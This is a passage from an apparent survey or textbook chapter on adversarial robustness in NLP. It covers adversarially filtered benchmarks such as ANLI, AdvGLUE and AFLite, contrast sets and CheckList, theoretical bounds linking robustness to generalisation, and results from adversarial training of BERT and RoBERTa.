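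AFLite, a later method, removes whole examples instead of replacing wrong answers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe how it works. A partly trained model turns each example into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then learn the task from these numbers, each using a different random subset of the data, and predict the labels of examples outside their subset. If $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for example $i$, and $y_i$ its label, its predictability is

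$$\tilde{p}(i)=\frac{\left|\{\hat{y}\in E(i):\hat{y}=y_i\}\right|}{|E(i)|}$$

AFLite removes examples whose predictability is above a threshold, trains new classifiers on the rest, and repeats until a round removes few examples. It needs no human writers, but it can only select from the examples it starts with, including any with wrong labels.

### Tests that do not target a model

Contrast sets and CheckList test for similar weaknesses without using a model's errors to choose the examples. An expert makes a contrast set by slightly editing examples from a held-out test set, usually so that the correct label changes. In one film review, changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious", along with a few similar edits, turns the verdict from negative to positive. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's output while editing, because this would bias the examples towards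 that model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

The main measure is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every example right, including the original. For $m$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_m$, it is

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in G_j}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

BERT classified 93.8% of the film reviews in the original test set correctly and 84.2% of the edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder to understand.

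These numbers also show what kind of mistake BERT made. If it got about 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits wrong, these errors add up to 22.0% of the pairs. BERT made at least one error on 22.2% of the pairs, so it almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. Since there are only two labels and the edit is meant to reverse the correct one, BERT gave both reviews the same label whenever it got exactly one right. Nearly all the inconsistent pairs therefore look like cases of excessive stability.

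Consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets every example right, falls as groups get larger, even if accuracy on each example stays the same. A model that gets each example right 90% of the time, independently of the others, has 81% consistency on groups of two and 53% on groups of six. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal a fault but cannot show there are no others, because nobody can write every possible edit.

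CheckList borrows from software engineering, where developers test each function of a program separately. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) arrange the tests in a grid. The rows are abilities such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and the columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

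A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" can easily produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food". Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models with held-out accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives their failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
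|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

Failure rates like these depend heavily on the template. A system that misreads one construction may fail every sentence built from it, so a 100% failure rate can come from a single fault. The labels can also cause failures. BERT's training data had only positive and negative labels, and it failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral only when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

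CheckList is most useful for finding faults that a developer can fix. The team behind one commercial sentiment system used it to find new bugs, even after extensive testing. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

### What the score estimates

A held-out score estimates accuracy on $P$ because the test is a random sample from it. The other tests choose their examples differently.

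| Test | What the examples are | Models that shaped the set | Does it adapt to the model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | A random sample from $P$ | None | No |
| New attack | Variants of held-out texts | The model tested | Yes |
| AdvGLUE | Saved variants, plus hand-made examples | Mainly BERT and RoBERTa | No |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool a model | BERT, then RoBERTa | No |
| HellaSwag | Real endings with filtered wrong ones | GPT and BERT | No |
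| Contrast sets | Expert edits of held-out texts | None directly | No |
| CheckList | Templates and systematic edits | None directly | No |

An adversarial benchmark score does not estimate accuracy on the texts a developer is likely to care about. AdvGLUE, for example, includes film reviews that were altered until they fooled three particular models, and no website receives a stream of such reviews. DeBERTa's score of 60.9 on AdvGLUE therefore does not mean that it would classify about 61% of texts correctly in use, where most texts are easier. The score does not measure DeBERTa's accuracy under attack either, because nobody searched for changes that would fool DeBERTa.

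The verified error rate in ANLI comes closer to estimating a definite quantity, which is how often paid writers with a limited number of attempts fool the model they are writing against. Measuring this rate for a new model requires people to write new examples, whereas the saved test set can be reused with almost no effort.

When a benchmark consists of one model's mistakes, another model's score depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose models A and B each label 900 of 1,000 test examples correctly and share 40 of their mistakes. On a benchmark made of A's 100 mistakes, A would score 0% and B would score 60%, even though they were equally accurate on the original test.

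| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 840 | 60 |
| B wrong | 60 | 40 |

If a tester keeps only the 100 examples that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. If the tester filters against B instead, B scores 0% and A scores 60%. The models are equally accurate on the full test, and the choice of filter alone determines which looks better. In general, B's score on the set filtered against A is

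$$\Pr\left[f_B(x)=y \mid f_A(x)\neq y\right]=1-\frac{\Pr\left[f_A(x)\neq y,\ f_B(x)\neq y\right]}{R(f_A)}$$

A worse model can even score higher. If model C gets only 850 of the 1,000 examples right but shares just 30 mistakes with A, it scores 70% on the set filtered against A, ten points above B.

### The case against filtering

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering because a model can rank higher on the leaderboard by making either fewer errors or different ones, and its rank doesn't show which. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to pretrain the filter model.

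Bowman and Dahl's other main objection is that adversarial filtering can reduce a benchmark's coverage. If the filter model handles negation well, most examples with negation disappear from the benchmark, and a new model that mishandles negation would lose few points. Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks that cover the full range of language in a task, have reliable labels, are large enough to detect small differences and discourage harmful social biases. In their view, collecting a model's failures achieves none of this by itself. They prefer better and larger ordinary test sets, and they estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

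Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter model matters. They fine-tuned 18 models of varying strength on four datasets, two for NLI and two for multiple-choice reasoning. They used each model as the basis for AFLite to filter the test examples, then scored all 18 models on each filtered set. The scored models came from separate training runs, and the results are averages over several runs.

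Stronger filters made the tests harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter, especially on the NLI datasets. When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

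Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise. On the most heavily filtered NLI sets, the scores lie between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 examples remained, the 95% interval around each score would extend three points either side, enough to obscure many of the differences between models. But noise would raise a model's rank as often as lower it, so it does not explain why models consistently ranked lower when the filtering model was closely related to them.

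The five people who had originally labelled the examples also agreed less on those that survived, and agreement fell further as the filter got stronger. Wrong labels would produce this pattern. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and that the filter keeps every pair where the model disagrees with the given label, including all 30 mislabelled ones. If the model gets 80% of the other 970 right, the filter keeps 224 pairs, of which 13% are mislabelled. If it gets 94% right, the filter keeps 88 pairs, of which 34% are mislabelled. Phang and colleagues recognise that some pairs with low agreement are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. For those, they recommend testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, instead of scoring it against one label.

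ANLI has a similar bias against its target models. Nie and colleagues' results allow a fairly close comparison on round 3, whose examples target RoBERTa. BERT, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the first two rounds, scored 33.4%. RoBERTa, trained on the same data and one further dataset, scored 20.4%. A ranking based on this test alone would wrongly put BERT ahead of RoBERTa, which was about five points more accurate on MultiNLI.

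Filtering a benchmark against a model makes rankings that include that model or its relatives hard to trust, although the model does not always come last. BERT was the filter for HellaSwag and still scored highest, at 47.3%, ahead of GPT at 41.7%. The filter had chosen among wrong answers instead of collecting BERT's mistakes, and crowd workers had then replaced wrong answers that seemed realistic, which raised BERT's score again. On AdvGLUE, ELECTRA scored below RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa had helped to select the examples.

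### How the builders respond

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections when they presented Dynabench. They accept that examples may depend too heavily on the target model, and they propose asking people to fool several models with different designs. The fourth round of NLI collection on Dynabench uses two models. Kiela and colleagues did not think the problem was serious yet, because results on ANLI did not differ dramatically between models, but the 13-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa suggests that it was already large enough to reverse a ranking. Phang and colleagues agree that using several models might make the test fairer, but they expect it to keep favouring examples with low agreement.

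Human checking is a better way to deal with unreliable labels. In Dynabench and AdvGLUE, people check the labels of examples that fool a model, whereas Phang and colleagues kept the original labels in their filtered sets. Their finding of low agreement is therefore a stronger argument against automatic filtering than against carefully checked benchmarks. But checking removes only the examples whose labels the checkers reject, and it cannot restore the easy examples that a benchmark left out.

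To deal with missing coverage, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing each model on every round so far and on good ordinary test sets. This would show if a new model fails at something earlier models had mastered, provided an older test covers it. They accept that nobody can make a test fair to models that do not exist yet, but hope that a varied group of current models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones.

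Another objection is that adversarial examples cost more to collect. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues are betting that adversarial examples stay useful for longer, which would make up for the higher price.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowman and Dahl support adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool several systems and organisers compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each one. Each system is therefore tested on examples written to fool it, rather than examples that fooled another system. Dynabench's live error rates could provide this comparison if the same people attacked each model under the same rules.

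### Old tests and new models

Every fixed test becomes less informative as models approach the top score, and an adversarial one also becomes less relevant as newer models replace those it was built to challenge. SWAG was hard for the models of early 2018 but easy for BERT by the end of that year. ANLI stayed hard for longer, and the original GPT-3 scored barely above chance on it in 2020. The ANLI and AdvGLUE scores in this section come from models from 2019 to 2021, so they don't show how well current models perform.

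Researchers still use tests of this kind. Asante and colleagues, for instance, also tested Qwen 2.5 on AdvGLUE++, an extended version of AdvGLUE. But a high score from a newer model is limited evidence of robustness. A model that got 95% on ANLI would have shown it avoids the mistakes of BERT and RoBERTa models from 2019, though a determined writer with ten attempts might still fool it regularly. ANLI's data is also public, so a recent language model may have seen the test pairs during training.

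AdvGLUE avoids the last problem by keeping its test set hidden and asking developers to upload their models. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) also takes uploaded models. It scores them on Dynabench's tasks and lets anyone query them in real time, so people can look for new failures in a model instead of relying only on examples that fooled an older one.

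## Does theory predict that robustness brings generalisation?

Some theorems prove that a classifier's stability under small changes to a text limits its error on new texts, while others describe tasks where a robust classifier has to be less accurate. These results rarely contradict one another because they rest on different assumptions about the data and about how far the new data may differ from the old.

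### Stability and the held-out test

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, study the gap between a model's loss on its training examples and its expected loss on fresh examples from the same distribution. They divide all possible labelled inputs into $K$ cells, chosen without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if the trained model's loss on any training example differs by at most $\epsilon$ from its loss on any other input in the same cell. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

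$$\left|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\right|\le\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term covers differences within a cell. The second covers the chance that some cells have more or fewer training examples than expected from their true probability, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

With 1,000 cells, 100,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.12. With 100,000 cells it is 1.18, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. Text needs far more cells than that. If every word belongs to one of 1,000 groups of synonyms, there are $10^{30}$ combinations for texts of ten words. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces this problem with a bound that depends only on the training sample. This bound was exponentially tighter in simulations on common datasets.

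Even a tight bound would limit only the gap between training and expected loss. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly robust with two cells, one per label. With 10,000 training examples, its expected error is within three percentage points of its training error, but both are about 50% on a balanced task. A model may also generalise well without coming from a robust algorithm (*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, 2024). Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish as the data grows. However, their main bound assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so it applies to the held-out test but not to reviews from a new website.

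### Distributions within a radius

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, extend the argument to shifted distributions, measuring the shift with the Wasserstein distance. This can be pictured as the distance that remains after each text in one collection is paired with a text in another so that the pairs are as close as possible. One version uses the largest distance within a pair, and another uses the root mean square over all pairs.

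Suppose the distance between two texts is the furthest that any word has to move in embedding space to turn one into the other, and that synonyms lie within 0.5 of each other and unrelated words more than 1 apart. "The plot is dull and the acting is poor" can then become "The plot is tedious and the acting is weak" without any word moving more than 0.5. Rewriting every review in a collection this way would produce a new collection within a radius of 0.5 of the old one. A collection of medical notes such as "Mild chest pain since Monday, no fever, lungs clear" would lie outside that radius, because no film review matches such a note word for word, and even the best pairing leaves some words more than 1 apart. With the root-mean-square version of the distance, a few texts can move far while the collection stays within the radius. If one text in a hundred moved by 2 and the others stayed the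 same, the distance would be 0.2.

The core of the argument fits in one line. If every text in $Q$ is an allowed variant of a text in $P$ with the same correct label, then each error on $Q$ also counts towards the worst-case error on $P$:

$$R_Q(f)\le R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

The invented model B had a worst-case error of 20.8%, so its error on any such $Q$ is at most 20.8%. Its error on the new domain was 30%, so the new domain cannot consist of allowed variants of the old texts. Model A had a worst-case error of 62%, which gives a very weak bound, yet its error on the new domain was only 10%. The inequality limits a robust model's error on distributions like $Q$, but it does not show which of two models will have the lower error.

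Yi and colleagues prove a version for models trained on a finite sample. Their result uses the largest change in loss that any perturbation of size up to $2r$ can cause, averaged over the training texts. If this average is at most $\epsilon$, then the worst expected loss on any distribution within radius $r$ differs from the training loss by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data. The radius is measured with the version of the distance that uses the most distant pair. Under further assumptions, they prove that adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs chosen to raise its error, produces a model that meets the condition on the average.

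The term that shrinks with more data can be very large because it contains the factor $(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}$, where $d_0$ is the number of dimensions of the input and $D$ is the greatest distance between two inputs. For a single word with a 300-dimensional embedding, $D=1$ and $r=0.5$, this factor is $600^9$, or about $10^{25}$, and the bound is uninformative without a similar number of training examples. For realistic amounts of text, the theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not give a usable figure.

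Yi and colleagues accept that their bounds become uninformative for distant data, such as cartoons when the training images are photographs. They also assume that the relation between input and label stays fixed, which can be false when the domain changes. For example, the word "negative" is unfavourable in a sentence about a film's reviews but usually favourable in one about a biopsy.

Training for a larger radius also has a drawback. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with a method that minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen radius. For ordinary training, the paper's bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions, and an example shows that this growth can occur. For the robust method, only the distance beyond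 the radius counts, so if the new data is 0.5 away and the radius is 0.3, about 0.2 remains. But the bound also includes a penalty that grows with the radius, so extending the radius to cover medical notes could add more to the bound than it removes. A developer who knows nothing about the coming shift has no principled way to set the radius.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict because of the task itself. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs such a task with two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. In a film review, $x_1$ might be an explicit verdict, and the others might be words slightly more common in favourable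 reviews.

Let $\eta=2/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.02, and the sign of any one of them matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Their average is much more informative, because averaging $d$ independent values reduces the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt d$. A classifier that answers with the sign of the average is correct with probability

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal N\left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt d},\tfrac1d\right)>0\right]=\Phi\left(\frac{2/\sqrt d}{1/\sqrt d}\right)=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%$$

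where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Now let an attacker shift every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the correct label. The mean of the average moves from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2.3%. With 10,000 features, each has moved by only 0.04. The same shift cannot change the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

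Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every classifier. If $x_1$ is correct with probability $p$ and a classifier's clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. For 99% clean accuracy and $p=0.95$, the limit is 19%. In this example, $x_1$ is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 1% error overall can fail on at most a fifth of these, so on the rest it must follow the weak features against $x_1$. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct $x_1$ and misleading weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the earlier kind, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. More training data does not help, because the conflict is a property of the data distribution.

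The task has only one source of data, but others are easy to add. The last two rows of the table describe invented sources in which one kind of feature is no longer related to the label.

| Test data | Average of weak features | $x_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 97.7% | 95% |
| Same source, under attack | 2.3% | 95% |
| New source, weak features uninformative | 50% | 95% |
| New source, $x_1$ uninformative | 97.7% | 50% |

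The robust classifier is far better on one new source and far worse on the other. Greater robustness therefore improves generalisation only if the features that withstand the attack also stay informative in the new source.

### Fragile features and overly robust ones

Real datasets also contain fragile features that predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature $g$ useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb E[y\,g(x)]>0$. The feature is robustly useful if this correlation stays positive when an attacker changes each input to reduce it. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is "non-robust".

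To find out how much such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and altered each image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen category, which became its new label. An altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to a person. A new model trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, they gave all images from the same true category the same wrong label, so a model that relied on the visible content would misclassify the test images. A model trained on this version still reached 43.7%.

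Fragile features are therefore real signals within a dataset, and a model that stops using them may lose clean accuracy. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment cannot show whether fragile features work on other data. Some adversarial examples may have nothing to do with useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of model weights, and removing them need not reduce accuracy.

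Conversely, a feature can be robust but useful only in one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such features can mislead robust training. In their toy task, one feature determines the correct label. A second feature, always +1 or −1, agrees with the label 50.5% of the time in general. Cleaning the data raises that agreement within the dataset, to about 95% with suitable settings. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then about 95% accurate on the dataset, even if an attacker can move every feature by 0.99, because that cannot change the feature's sign. Outside the dataset, its accuracy is only 50.5%.

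Text has features like this, such as hypothesis length in SNLI. Replacing words one for one cannot change a hypothesis's length, so a classifier that relied on length alone would have an attack success rate of 0% under synonym substitution. Making a model robust to synonyms therefore does not require it to stop relying on length.

### Too few examples

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Both the ordinary and the robust model had 100% accuracy on their training images, so neither was too small to fit them.

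Raghunathan and colleagues reproduce this with a staircase function, where the task is to round the input to the nearest integer. Most inputs are already integers, and a few lie slightly to either side. Ordinary training fits a straight line through the integers, which is almost right and takes few examples to learn. Robust training must give each integer and the inputs close to it the same answer, so it has to learn a flat step around every integer. With 40 examples, the robust model misses many steps and does worse than the ordinary one, but with 25,000 it does better. Unlabelled inputs can close most of the gap, because the ordinary model can supply approximate labels for them.

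The effect reverses if the correct answer is the same everywhere. The robust solution is then a flat line, and robust training helps at every sample size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when data was scarce. But *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes other image experiments, with only 20 or 50 examples, in which stronger adversarial training lowered accuracy even under attack.

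Whether robustness helps generalisation depends on whether stability makes the rule simpler or more complicated. Treating "film" and "movie" as one word leaves a sentiment classifier with less to learn. Words such as "race", whose synonyms depend on the context, add exceptions that take more examples to learn. A text task could therefore behave like either version of the staircase.

### Do the classes overlap?

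Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task comes from overlapping classes, and they do not find such overlap in real image datasets. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. On such a distribution, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate. It is also perfectly robust to changes smaller than $r$, because an input that moves by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other.

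In four image datasets, training images with different labels were at least three times as far apart as the usual size of an attack, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from training methods and is not intrinsic. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 44% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one method's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%.

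The proof relies on the distance from an input to every possible member of each class, and knowing those distances amounts to already knowing the correct labels. Gaps between the images in a dataset are only indirect evidence about the classes. In the handwritten digits, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which would allow robustness up to about 0.37. But when Tramèr and colleagues' program changed 100 images by at most 0.3, people agreed on a new digit for 21 of them. A classifier robust up to 0.37 would have kept the old label for all 21.

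Text datasets can be misleading in the same way. The classes look far apart because two film reviews chosen at random share few phrases, but a tiny edit can change the correct label, as in the contrast sets and the sentence about Anna and Smith. Text classes may therefore be separated when the allowed set is a careful list of synonyms, but not when it includes small edits in general.

### From pixels to words

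The argument that links worst-case error to error on a nearby distribution needs only a set of allowed variants, so it applies to words as well as pixels. Arguments that need differentiable losses and small continuous steps apply to embeddings but not to words. The attack in Tsipras and colleagues' task moves every feature a little, whereas a text attacker changes a few words a lot. A classifier that averages many weak features is vulnerable to both. With 100 weak features, moving 20 of them by 2 each shifts the average as much as moving all 100 by 0.4, and either change reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

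One way to apply continuous theory to text is to prove stability over a whole region of embedding space that contains every allowed synonym. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) take a word's synonyms to be its nearest neighbours within a set distance. They then calculate a matrix $\mathcal M$ whose entry $\mathcal M_{ij}$ limits how fast output $i$ can change with input number $j$. If a substitution changes the input numbers by $\delta_j$, then output $i$ changes by at most

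$$\sum_j \mathcal M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

If every entry is 0.1 and a synonym changes three numbers by 0.2 each, no output can change by more than 0.06, so a label that leads by more than 0.12 cannot change. *S-GBT* (2026) builds on this by also controlling how the model's gradients vary. Such guarantees can be too cautious, because the region they cover includes points that correspond to no word. They also depend on the list of synonyms, and a real attacker may use words that are not on it.

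*CluCERT* (2025) avoids embedding distances by counting changed words. The method repeatedly classifies a text from a random selection of its words. If an attacker changes $d$ of $n$ words and each selection keeps $s$, the chance that a selection contains no changed word is

$$\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

If two words of a 100-word text are changed, 81% of the possible ten-word selections contain neither change. The classifier gives the same result on those selections for the original and altered texts, so the share of selections that produce any given label can differ by at most 19 percentage points. Neither kind of guarantee covers a text from a new domain, which differs in nearly every word.

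For ordinary variation in wording and formatting, a bound on the worst case may matter less than the average effect. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) show that random changes to a prompt can shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, and that subtracting a correction can sometimes restore accuracy. They argue that low sensitivity does not ensure robustness when this average shift is large. However, the average shift cannot exceed the model's maximum sensitivity times the size of the change. A low enough maximum sensitivity would therefore limit both the average and worst-case effects, although it may be impractical to achieve in a large model.

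### Can robustness carry over to a new task?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Both analyse linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. For tasks that require predicting a number, *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proves that the shift in task distribution that a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity allows at least twice the shift. Tests on 21 language models with up to seven billion parameters agreed with this only qualitatively, and only when the models could learn from their prompts.

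In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studies classification and comes closer to proving that robustness carries over to new tasks. A model with enough layers, adversarially trained on many tasks, can approach the lowest possible error under attack on tasks it has never seen. It needs only unaltered examples in the prompt, and the gap to the lowest possible error shrinks in inverse proportion to their number. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

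Clean accuracy still suffers, for a reason similar to the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task. If the features have mean $\mu y$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the most accurate classifier weights them by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, while the most robust one uses $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the size of the attack. For example, a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is as informative as an independent feature with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, but a small attack can reverse the second. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first, because its values are smaller. Against an attack of total size 0.129, the most robust classifier weights them equally.

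| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| Most robust | 86.3% | 82.0% |

The unseen tasks in Kumano's proof are also closely related to the training tasks. Each new task rotates the feature directions but keeps $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ fixed, so the balance between strong and fragile signals stays the same. The theorem does not cover changes in that balance, which could occur in a move from film reviews to medical notes.

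## Does training against word and character changes help on new data?

Adversarial training, the most common defence against attacks, usually makes the attack used in training less successful. There is less evidence that it also raises accuracy on text from new sources, partly because few studies of defences test their models on such text.

### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to make its average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each text with the largest loss that any allowed variant can cause:

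$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

The program finds a variant that is harmful for the current weights, updates the weights to reduce the loss on it, and then has to search again because the model has changed.

In adversarial training on text, the inner step is an attack like TextFooler. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, count a median of $10^{31}$ possible variants per IMDB film review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A greedy search tries only a tiny fraction of these, but TextFooler still averaged 1,134 queries per review against BERT. At that rate, attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take about 23 million queries. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because it would have been too slow.

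### Making the attack cheap

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack called A2T ("Attacking to Training") that is faster than TextFooler. A2T computes the gradient of the loss once and ranks words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding, whereas TextFooler queries the classifier once per word. A2T takes synonyms from a list prepared in advance and checks sentence similarity with a small model that needs a tenth as much memory as TextFooler's. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

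Yoo and Qi also attack less often. They generate adversarial examples once per pass through the training data, and only enough to equal 20% of the training set. Generating more did not reliably make the model more robust. They train the model on the original and altered texts together and weight the two losses equally.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa in this way on IMDB, MR, Yelp and SNLI, then attacked them with A2T and four attacks not used in training. One of the four, PSO, takes its synonyms from a dictionary called HowNet. The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after adversarial training.

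| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

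Across both models, the four unfamiliar attacks succeeded less often in 30 of 32 comparisons, but the drop was often very small. Protection was strongest on IMDB, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to about 32% (calculated from the success rates and clean accuracies). On MR and SNLI, TextFooler and PWWS still succeeded at least 80% of the time.

Adversarial training looks much more effective when the model is tested on saved adversarial examples than when it faces a new attack. On IMDB, the adversarially trained BERT correctly labelled 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT. But a new TextFooler search against the trained model found changes that fooled it on 66% of reviews.

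### Six of eight

Yoo and Qi measured generalisation by testing each model, without further training, on a second dataset for the same task. They also trained models with a variant, A2T-MLM, which replaces words with BERT's predictions instead of listed synonyms.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | Yelp | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% |
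| BERT | MR | Yelp | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% |
| BERT | Yelp | IMDB | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% |
| BERT | SNLI | MultiNLI | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | Yelp | 94.09% | 94.41% | 94.48% |
| RoBERTa | MR | Yelp | 93.42% | 93.45% | 92.93% |
| RoBERTa | Yelp | IMDB | 91.94% | 91.86% | 90.44% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | MultiNLI | 77.66% | 77.88% | 74.82% |

A2T improved out-of-domain accuracy in six of the eight cases, by at most 0.93 points. It reduced accuracy in the other two, by as much as 2.15 points, and the average change across all eight was an increase of 0.01 points. If A2T had no effect and each case were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, at least six of the eight would show a gain about 14% of the time. Clean accuracy also rose in six of the eight cases, by at most about half a point.

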